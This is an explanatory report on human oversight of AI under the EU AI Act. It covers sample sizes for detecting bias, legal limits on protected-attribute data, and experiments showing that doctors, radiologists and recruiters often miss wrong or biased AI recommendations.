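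A test that finds no difference between groups is weak evidence of fairness when the sample is small. With 100 applicants in each group, it would miss a real difference between rates of 30 and 40 percent about two times in three. Singh and colleagues suggest that firms auditing their own systems might prefer to reverse the test, assuming the system is unfair unless the evidence shows otherwise.

Comparing error rates takes even more data, because the share of suitable people selected is calculated from suitable applicants only. In an example with software that predicts income, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to compare that share as to compare selection rates.

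### Who is in a position to notice

Even a hiring manager who remembers all 20 applicants will not reliably detect a difference of this size. An employer that receives 100 applications a year, half of them from women, would need about seven years to reach 356 in each group, and the provider will probably have changed the software by then. A large employer might reach that number in one hiring round, and a provider with many customers might need only days if it can see the outcomes.

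Whoever holds the larger dataset has to be careful when combining figures from different posts. If women apply more often than men for posts where few applicants succeed, the combined figures can show a gap even though the software selects women and men at the same rate for each post. Analysing each post separately solves that problem but makes each sample smaller.

Some tools try to give a reviewer who sees a single case other cases to compare it with. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) imagine a university employee, Unica, who oversees software that scores applicants to a PhD programme using their last institution's ranking, their grades and a test result. They propose a monitor that searches for similar applicants, real or invented, to whom the software would give very different scores. If a slightly different institution ranking changes the score drastically, Unica has a reason to look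 more closely. Somebody must first decide which applicants count as similar and how far their scores may differ. The monitor could miss unfairness that is consistent, for instance if the institution ranking itself puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage.

Barach's method changes an applicant's protected attributes, and features closely linked to them, to the values of the favoured group and has the software score the applicant again. If a rejected applicant would now pass, the method flags the case for the reviewer and lists the features responsible. On US census records that stood in for hiring data, reviewing 5 percent of decisions in the method's suggested order uncovered 55 percent of the people who counted as harmed under its definition, compared with 6 percent when cases were chosen by group membership.

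Those figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because "harmed" meant that the software's decision changed under the method's own test. The method also misses any linked feature that nobody has specified. Changing the entry for sex in a table is easy, but testing the interview software this way would require a video of the same person giving the same answers in a different accent.

### Data on protected attributes

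Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them. EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, including ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so an employer can compare women with men under the ordinary data protection rules. Checking whether the transcription fault harms people of a particular ethnic origin is legally harder.

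Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that until 2026 the AI Act's permission to process such data to detect bias covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Union then extended it to deployers, partly because their own actions can cause bias, as when a manager overrides low scores more readily for some groups than for others. The employer must show that the processing is strictly necessary, record why other data would not do, use safeguards such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), control and document access, and delete the data afterwards.

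Two conditions make the sample sizes above hard to reach. Small employers would reach 356 applicants per group fastest by pooling their records, but Article 4a forbids them to pass the sensitive data to other parties. They might be able to exchange only counts, which need not identify anyone, though a lawyer would have to confirm that. Employers must also delete the data when its retention period ends, even if they have found no bias, which makes it difficult to build up seven years of records.

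In a joint opinion of January 2026, summarised by the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. Even when the processing is permitted, the data may be incomplete, because applicants may decline to state their ethnic origin. If those who decline differ from the rest, the comparison will be skewed.

### Whose standard binds the overseer

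Suppose a provider promises in its documentation that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the highest, and an overseer finds that one group's rate is 75 percent of the highest. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the provider's threshold does not bind the overseer. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, so the overseer has to consider EU non-discrimination law instead.

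Non-discrimination law has no such number. Laux and Ruschemeier write that it has so far relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. An employer could look at three women and four men and reasonably decide that the process was fair. A court might find a ratio of 0.85 troubling if the remaining gap came from a pointless diploma requirement. The ground truth can therefore differ among the provider, the deployer, the legislature and the courts.

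The AI Act does little to settle what counts as a discriminatory output. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, count five mentions of fairness in the Act and find no definition in its binding text. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, mentions equal access, gender equality and the absence of discriminatory impacts. Bambauer and Zarsky complain more broadly that many AI policy documents criticise a tool for one kind of unfairness without addressing whether the remedy would make another kind worse.

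This leaves much of the choice to the employer. If the employer does not write down which comparison matters and how large a gap calls for action, each overseer will apply their own standard, and nobody can say afterwards whether an overseer should have caught an output they let through.

### How anyone could prove automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual does not necessarily fulfil the provider's duty to enable awareness of automation bias, because Article 14 demands effective oversight. Evidence that the bias occurred could therefore help show a breach, but they explain why it would be hard to get.

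A single decision will rarely be enough to show automation bias, since a manager who watched the whole video may also accept an unfair score. Psychologists usually demonstrate the bias in experiments with many decisions, and recreating an employer's oversight process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Standardised tests may be developed, but researchers still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, an established test for unconscious bias, predicts behaviour. That test also measures mental associations, whereas automation bias is mainly a problem of attention.

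Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses to examine the conditions of oversight, including what information overseers received and how quickly they decided. If the log shows that a manager approved each score within eight seconds and the videos last ten minutes, the manager can't have watched them. But the log doesn't show whether any of the scores were wrong or what the unbiased outcome would have been. In a discrimination case, the unbiased outcome depends on the disputed standard.

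The Act does not name the opposite failing, rejecting sound outputs too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier think this omission may encourage providers to design systems that push overseers to reject sound outputs. Needless overrides can also violate someone's rights, for instance if a manager rejects an applicant's deserved high score.

### Rights other than non-discrimination

The fundamental rights that oversight should protect go well beyond equal treatment. In some cases a single output gives the overseer a strong hint, but the hint seldom settles the legal question:

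| Right | What one output might show | What the overseer must find out elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A summary of an interview mentions the applicant's illness | Whether the employer had a lawful reason to use that information |
| Reputation | A background report says that an applicant stole from an employer | Whether it is true, and whether the law counts the statement as defamatory |
| Dignity | A realistic nude image of an identifiable person | Whether that person consented |
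| Fair procedure | Often nothing | Whether the person could put their case, and how far the decision depended on the software |

The false accusation is the easiest to judge because it is also inaccurate, so the overseer can check the facts. Consent is harder to judge because an overseer at an image service can see that a picture is realistic and intimate, but not whether the person agreed to it. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, which the amendment describes as a threat to dignity and private life. If the system edited an existing picture, the overseer also needs the original, because the ban does not cover edits that leave the degree of exposure and the nature of any sexual activity unchanged.

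Whether a procedure is fair depends on how the decision was made. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even where a person had real power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. This might be the case where a manager reads every file but almost always follows the score, and finding out would require examining a long series of decisions.

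When software assists a court, an overseer has no outside answer to compare its output with. The overseer can check whether a draft ruling cites real evidence, but as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is through another legal procedure.

People who review single outputs and people who analyse group data would both miss some kinds of unfairness. Corrêa and colleagues describe a student who keeps doing badly in assessments because of a learning disability, undiagnosed mental health problems or difficulties at home. Software could mark the student's work accurately and treat every group alike, and the teacher would still learn what was wrong only by talking to the student.

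## Experiments on inaccurate outputs and malfunctions

Much of the recent experimental work with known errors tested doctors, and most of it measured whether the doctor's final answer was right, which isn't quite the same as whether the doctor noticed a fault. This difference affects many of the figures below.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias among doctors who use ChatGPT. The researchers ran the trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers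 put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for doctors given flawed ones. The doctors with unaltered recommendations also got their first-choice diagnosis right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 for first-choice diagnosis.

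These figures average over all six cases, so they don't give the share of errors caught. If the doctors with flawed recommendations did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, a rough estimate is that their first choice was right in about 62 percent of the altered ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Some of those right answers may have come from doctors who never saw the error, since only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial shows that doctors who had taken the course were still vulnerable to flawed recommendations, but it can't show whether the course helped because it had no untrained group.

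A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning display with 72 doctors, who received recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Both groups received the flawed recommendations, so the trial had no error-free group for measuring the effect of the errors.

Errors that researchers insert deliberately may differ from the ones a model makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own errors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA and could change theirs. CORA is a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. After seeing CORA's answers,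 they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

When CORA was wrong, doctors did worse after seeing its answer, which the average does not show. According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or one in eight. The doctors' own answers had been right in 48 of those 92 cases, but after they saw CORA's answer, they were right in only 31, or about a third. They changed 17 correct answers to wrong ones, and no doctor corrected an initially wrong answer in these cases.

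The doctors also judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported CORA. Chanda and colleagues see a safety risk in this, and a convincing citation could plausibly lead doctors to stop checking too early. But the comparison doesn't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds, because the doctors rated the sources after reading the answer. Those already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously.

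In the same counts, doctors who had not yet seen any advice were right in 73 percent of the cases where CORA was right, but in only 52 percent of the cases where it was wrong. The AI tended to fail on questions that doctors also found hard. Checking an AI by solving the problem oneself is therefore less reliable when the AI is wrong, which is when the check is most needed. Experimenters who insert errors into cases without regard to difficulty will not reproduce this pattern, and may make errors look easier to catch than they are.

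Some of the most dramatic figures come from an older experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists graded this share of the mammograms correctly:

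| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The scale has several grades, so some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong grade. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

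Doctors also check text that software drafts for them, and here the evidence is more encouraging, at least for errors that appear on the page. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Omissions are harder to catch, because the reader has to realise that something is missing. In one simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which quickly adds up over a day of appointments.

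### How often people accept right and wrong advice

Most experiments use one task and one AI, so their results may be specific to that task or that AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfake videos, judging news headlines and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. On average, the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

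People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right in these disagreements, people adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time.

People could barely tell wrong advice from correct advice and mostly kept their own answer. They rejected 80 percent of the wrong advice, but also 66 percent of the correct advice that contradicted them. If a rejection counts as a flag, these rates correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.4 and a criterion (c) of about −0.6.

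The 80 percent also leaves out the wrong outputs that people agreed with from the start. Berger and colleagues assume in their model that people don't change their minds when the AI agrees with them. On that assumption, the averages give roughly this picture for every 100 cases:

| | AI wrong (23 cases) | AI right (77 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| AI contradicts the person | 13 | 21 |
| Person rejects the AI's answer | about 10 | about 14 |
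| Share of all such outputs that people reject | about 45% | about 18% |

People therefore let through more than half of the wrong outputs, usually because they had made the same mistake. This fits the pattern among the dermatologists. The reported rate of resisting bad advice can therefore look good or poor, depending on whether it covers all wrong outputs or only those that contradicted the person's own answer.

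Bad advice did less harm here than in the mammogram experiment. Compared with people who had no AI, people with advice were about 5 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong and about 5 points more accurate when it was right. The harm may have been smaller because many participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The estimates vary in quality. For six datasets, the same people had judged cases with and without AI, but for the other four, Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people accepted advice by comparing separate groups.

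In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, recommendations shifted people's criterion but not their accuracy. People who received a plain recommendation took an average of 29 seconds per puzzle, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds.

The criterion also shifted during the session, which typically lasted 35 minutes. Participants did ten practice puzzles with feedback and then ten without. In two of the three groups that received recommendations, people required significantly less evidence in the second half. The criterion did not shift significantly among people who worked alone or explored the evidence without a recommendation. An employer comparing these interfaces on accuracy alone would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

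### When nothing looks wrong

In all these experiments, people could see the wrong answer, but a fault in software can stay hidden until someone runs the right test. *Looks Fine to Me* studied 36 people as they completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that automatic checks caught, and sometimes had a silent defect that those checks missed. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, clicks and heart activity.

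Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed silent defects and remained highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some tested the code without producing evidence that would expose the defect, and others had such evidence but misread it. These failures match the preconditions for monitoring that Gaube and colleagues set out. In many of these cases, participants would have appeared busy and attentive in a log of their clicks.

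Interviews with 12 regular AI users suggest how people get into this position. One said they checked a system's work at first, then left it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". Such a scare may wear off within a task or two, judging by how the programmers' scrutiny faded after a visible failure.

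There is much less evidence on malfunctions that develop over time. The closest test is the heart-recording experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, in which few participants reported that the AI had deteriorated. The studies of wrong advice above can't show whether people miss such a decline, because their systems mix right and wrong outputs but don't get worse during the session.

### People asked to judge the AI

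A few experiments come closer to oversight because they ask participants to assess the system rather than use its advice. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) simulated a safety audit. In the first of three experiments, 33 people examined 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked everyone the AI had supposedly detected. The AI missed nobody in a third of the sequences, people who were relatively hard to see in another third, and people in plain sight in the rest.

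Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100 and explained each rating in writing. They mentioned a miss in 63 percent of their explanations, and 67 percent of the sequences contained one, which suggests that they noticed almost all the misses. However, conditions were very favourable, because participants could compare the highlighted image with the original at their own pace and knew they were looking for errors.

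They were less consistent in judging how serious the misses were:

| What the AI did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Detected everyone | 95 |
| Missed people who were harder to see | 66 |
| Missed people in plain sight | 54 |
| Missed harder-to-see people far from the train and off the tracks | 82 |
| Missed harder-to-see people on the tracks, close to the train | 36 |

An instruction video had told participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger. They still marked it down far more when the person it missed was in danger. This makes sense for judging whether the train is safe, but it is a poor way to find faults in the detector. The weakness that makes the AI miss a distant person beside the track may later make it miss someone on the track, so an overseer who treats the first miss as minor could overlook an early warning.

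The length of a failure had surprisingly little effect on ratings. Participants were more lenient when the AI missed someone in only two of the ten images, but they gave about the same ratings whether it missed people in three images or all ten. When the AI missed people in plain sight, participants gave the individual images an average of 69 but the whole sequence only 54, so a company that averaged ratings of single images would get a more favorable result from the same people.

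The other two experiments added false alarms, such as a highlight on an object that the AI had mistaken for a person. Earlier research often found that false alarms damaged trust more than misses did, but Müller saw reasons to doubt this would hold for trains, where a miss can kill someone and a false alarm may only cause a delay. In the second experiment, participants noticed both kinds of mistake, mentioning misses in 30 percent of their explanations and false alarms in 28 percent. The type of mistake affected the ratings, but across the study people's position relative to the tracks had the strongest effect.

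### Long watches

In the train experiment, people saw a few dozen sequences in which errors were common. An overseer at work may watch for hours while almost nothing goes wrong, a situation psychologists have studied since long before current AI. In an experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

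*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper about language models, takes its hypothesis from this research, which it summarises as showing that detection declines as signals become rarer and the watch longer. None of the experiments described here tested whether people also get worse at detecting wrong AI outputs over a long watch. The doctors in Pakistan worked for 75 minutes at most, and the word puzzles took about half that. The programmers' fading scrutiny is a different effect, because it followed a visible failure and took one or two tasks, not hours.

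The finding probably applies best to overseers who watch live systems. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes the signals in vigilance experiments, which disappear if nobody notices them in time, from medical images, which stay on the screen until the reader moves on. Someone monitoring automated trains has to catch signals that disappear, whereas a recruiter checking scores can reopen a file, so a moment's inattention matters less.

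### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look at each image. Researchers have raised miss rates from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent just by making targets rarer, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent.

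Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in normal work but only 12 percent of the same cancers in the later session. The two settings may have differed in other ways, such as time pressure, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the result suggests that the effect isn't limited to student volunteers.

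Rarity mainly raises the criterion and leaves sensitivity about the same, so people also give fewer false alarms. They may also stop searching sooner. Some of this is a sensible response to the base rate, as the formula for the best criterion shows, but a criterion that suits ordinary consequences can still be dangerous when a miss would cause very serious harm.

Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the effect was stronger, or appeared only, when people learned after each case whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more things as targets when real ones became rare. Overseers usually get no such feedback on outputs they approve, but they may hear about their false alarms when a colleague looks into a flag and finds nothing. This uneven feedback could make them more reluctant to flag outputs, but these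 experiments did not test that.

Research has come close to showing the rare-target effect for AI outputs but has not quite shown it. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) studied searches for rare cancers with automated cues that highlighted suspicious areas. Earlier research had found that correct cues improved people's performance and incorrect cues harmed it. The rare target in Kunar's study was the cancer, whereas an overseer looks for a rare mistake by the software. An AI may often mark healthy tissue, which would make its mistakes common even though cancer is rare.

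*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) concerns people who label blood-cell images used to train AI. The rare target is again a type of cell. According to the paper, when reviewers all see the same low rate of targets, their errors become correlated, so combining their judgments removes fewer misses than it would if their errors were independent. At least some of this probably applies to rare AI errors, but the size of the effect there is unknown.

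### Do these results apply to appointed overseers?

The main objection to this literature is that it mostly studied the wrong people in the wrong conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) observes that research has concentrated on people who make decisions with AI, more than on people who monitor a running system. A doctor who consults ChatGPT wants a diagnosis. An overseer wants to know whether the system is at fault. Error rates in the experiments were also high:

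| Participants and task | Asked to assess the AI? | Share of outputs wrong | Result for wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 doctors, written cases | No | 50% in the group with flawed advice | First diagnosis right in about 62% (estimate) |
| 46 doctors, dermatology questions | Only whether citations supported its answer | 12.5% | Final answer right in 34% |
| 27 radiologists, mammograms | No | 24% | Grade right in 20 to 46%, depending on experience |
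| 1,229 people, ten datasets | No | 23% | People rejected about 45% (estimate) |
| 33 people, train images | Yes | 67% of sequences | People mentioned almost all misses |

Most participants were not told to look for faults, so their results probably understate what a person could catch if that were their job. The near-perfect detection in the train experiment also suggests this, although its errors were easy to see. But assigning someone to oversee an AI is not enough on its own, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were supervising an agent's work and still missed silent defects.

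Another difference between users and overseers, however, means that experiments with users overstate detection by overseers who only read and approve outputs. Users often form their own answer, which accounts for much of their resistance to bad advice. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's. An overseer who reviews 200 outputs a day won't solve each case from scratch, and may have nothing to rely on except a sense that an output looks odd.

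Experiments that score only the final answer can understate or overstate how often people detect AI errors. If a doctor distrusts the AI's wrong diagnosis but settles on a different wrong one, the answer counts as a failure even though the doctor noticed the problem. Detection is overstated when a doctor ignores the AI and gets the diagnosis right, because this counts as a success. Only experiments that ask people to flag faults avoid both problems.

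The high error rates in experiments most likely make people look better at catching errors than they would be at work. If wrong outputs, like cancers, are easier to miss when they are rare, overseers will miss a larger share of them when one output in a hundred is wrong than when one in four is. People also have good reason to check a reliable system less closely. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from AI, notes that high accuracy can increase the risk that people accept the remaining errors without detecting them. Seeing ten correct mammogram suggestions in an experiment builds much less trust than a year of good outputs might.

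Checking less can save time overall. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a reviewer who needs 3 minutes to check each of nine lines in a draft, where a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking everything takes 27 minutes, so it saves time overall only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600). If 1 percent do, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves an average of 6. The paper tested some of its predictions on an AI reviewer, but not on people. The AI reviewer checked more when it learned that errors were more common.

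Participants who see many errors may become suspicious of every output, in which case experiments overstate how often overseers would wrongly flag sound outputs. Experiments still overstate the share of flags that are correct, because errors are more common in them than in real use.

The participants in these experiments are a fair match for radiologists or recruiters who use AI as part of ordinary work. The main distortion is that the experiments contain more errors than real work does, so the real hit rates of these professionals are probably lower than the experiments suggest. For people whose only job is to look for faults, some biases in the experiments overstate the hit rate and others understate it, and nobody has measured which are larger. To find out, researchers would have to appoint participants as overseers and give them realistically few errors, which is expensive. At an error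 rate of 2 percent, each participant would have to review 1,000 outputs to encounter 20 wrong ones, which would take nearly 17 hours at a minute per output.

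## Experiments on discriminatory recommendations

Overseers can seldom tell from a single case that a recommendation is discriminatory. Researchers can address this by building a bias into a system and measuring how much it affects people's choices. Most of these experiments record only the choices, so they give clearer evidence of whether people corrected the bias than of whether they noticed it.

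### An early experiment with risk scores

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied the software that American courts use to estimate risk. They asked 554 people on a website for paid tasks how likely criminal defendants were to be rearrested or to miss their court date if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 real defendants from profiles that included race. Some participants also saw a risk score from software that did not use race.

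Other participants judged the same defendants without a score, so Green and Chen could calculate how strongly the score affected each estimate:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. When the score was lower than the estimate of people who hadn't seen it, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants but 0.54 for white ones. At those averages, if people without a score put a defendant's risk at 30 percent and the software puts it at 40, people who see the score would say about 37 percent for a Black defendant and 35 percent for a white one.

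Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30 percent, against 22 percent for white defendants). The difference seems to have come largely from facts such as earlier convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The software had already counted these facts, so participants were counting them twice.

Afterwards, participants rated how fair the software was. Their ratings were not significantly related to the actual difference between its false-positive rates for Black and white defendants. The false-positive rate is how often the software gave a high risk score to people who then did nothing wrong. However, participants had very little evidence to judge from, because each saw only 25 defendants and a typical participant would have seen perhaps two such mistakes.

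The participants were lay people, and judges may behave differently. But the experiment showed that people can add bias to a score when they use it, so an overseer may introduce some of the discrimination they are supposed to catch.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in two countries to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to do as many sums as possible, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 tokens that grew to 300, and could repay as much or as little as they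 liked.

The researchers then trained two AI systems for hiring and two for lending to predict which applicants would do well. In each pair, a "generic" AI used applicants' gender, nationality, age, education, income and score from an interview questionnaire, while a "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. Both generic systems strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out the two attributes reduced accuracy from about 91.5 to 84.5 percent.

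The system was "fair" only in a narrow sense, because it still used age, itself a protected attribute, and income, which may differ between women and men. The team had first tried a standard toolkit for reducing bias but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time.

Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times. Human resources staff earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned what their borrower had paid back. A third of the participants had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic, so a participant with the generic AI might see two plus signs next to "male" and two minus signs next to "female". The researchers told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told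 those with the fair AI that relying on it would prevent discrimination based on protected characteristics.

Although the bias was very easy to see, participants followed both systems equally often, and they followed neither much. Even when the overall grades were far apart, participants chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a page from the team behind the study, reports that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice.

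The advice still affected who was chosen:

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Deciders favoured women | No clear difference | Deciders favoured men |
| Italians and Germans | Deciders favoured Germans | Little change | Deciders favoured Germans more strongly |

A light influence was enough to reverse the original preference for women, presumably because that preference was also slight. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of the experiment, reports this reversal among male deciders. The generic AI's effect on nationality was greatest among Italian deciders, who had shown no bias against Italian applicants when they worked alone. German deciders had shown such a bias, and the fair AI did not change it.

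Participants said what kind of applicant they preferred before making their choices. Those who said they preferred women chose more women, and this link was about as strong with either AI as without one. The fair AI therefore did not override people's own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice) and see no automation bias.

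Participants with the generic AI may not have regarded its bias as a flaw. When Gaudeul and colleagues asked how fair the AI was, people gave the generic and the fair system similar ratings, even though they had been warned about the generic one. Some may have forgotten the warning or never taken it in. Others may have thought it reasonable to consider gender, since only 17 percent of all participants had called it irrelevant to their own choice. The experiment may have encouraged that view by asking everyone which gender and nationality they preferred and then showing them their answers in a table.

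Participants also had a financial reason to accept the bias. The applicants chosen by human resources staff had done about 60 sums on average, compared with about 65 for the generic AI's choices and 61 for the fair AI's. At the experiment's rates, always following the generic AI would have earned participants roughly 80 cents more, and always following the fair one about 20 cents more. The AIs' advantage may be overstated because the researchers had no separate data for testing the software. Employers create a similar incentive when they reward recruiters only for how well their hires perform.

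### What the professionals said about their employers

Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for follow-up interviews, and some also joined group workshops. They distinguished their own biases from those of their organisations and society. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view, and Gaudeul and colleagues found no willingness to challenge the organisation's guidelines. A German banker asked, "Whose perspective are we taking? The candidate or the bank?" and added that a bank is there to make money. Another comment was that the AI's decision was "absolutely understandable" from a statistical point of view.

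Most interviewees did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

The interviewers had shown the thirteen volunteers how the AI reached its recommendations and asked whether these were fair. The answers therefore suggest why someone might go along with a bias after learning of it, but not whether the volunteers would have noticed it unprompted. With so few volunteers, the interviews also can't show how common such views are. Still, their answers fit the choices in the main experiment, and better detection tools would do little to help an overseer who thinks objecting is not part of the job.

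### Shortlists with a hidden bias

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested a bias that nobody had pointed out. The study analysed 1,526 shortlisting decisions by 528 adults in the United States. The decisions covered 16 occupations, eight well paid (such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst) and eight badly paid (such as housekeeper and usher).

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men. Their names and their memberships of student or community groups suggested their ethnicity. ChatGPT had written the work histories, and 40 people had rated them so that the researchers could pick four of similar quality for each job. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Including him helped disguise the purpose of the study and tested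 whether participants were paying attention, since the researchers discarded any selection that included him.

Participants made their first shortlist without AI. For the other three, they saw a green tick or a red cross next to each candidate, supposedly from an AI. Neutral recommendations gave a tick to one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased ones gave ticks to both candidates from one group and to nobody else. For moderate bias, the researchers copied the rates at which three existing language models had favoured white candidates in a simulation, or reversed those rates to favour non-white candidates.

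With four qualified candidates and three places, every shortlist had either a white or a non-white majority. The table gives the share with a white majority, next to the share of AI recommendations that favoured white candidates:

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Badly paid jobs: AI | Badly paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
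| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they had no AI or when its recommendations were neutral. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them slightly less, but still in about 85 to 90 percent of cases.

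The 90 percent figure overstates the harm, because even a participant who followed every tick had to choose one candidate with a cross. If 90 percent of shortlists have a white majority, each white candidate has about a 95 percent chance of an interview and each non-white candidate about 55 percent. The impact ratio is therefore 0.58, compared with about 0.71 under moderate bias. Both ratios are well below the four-fifths threshold, even though the candidates were equally qualified.

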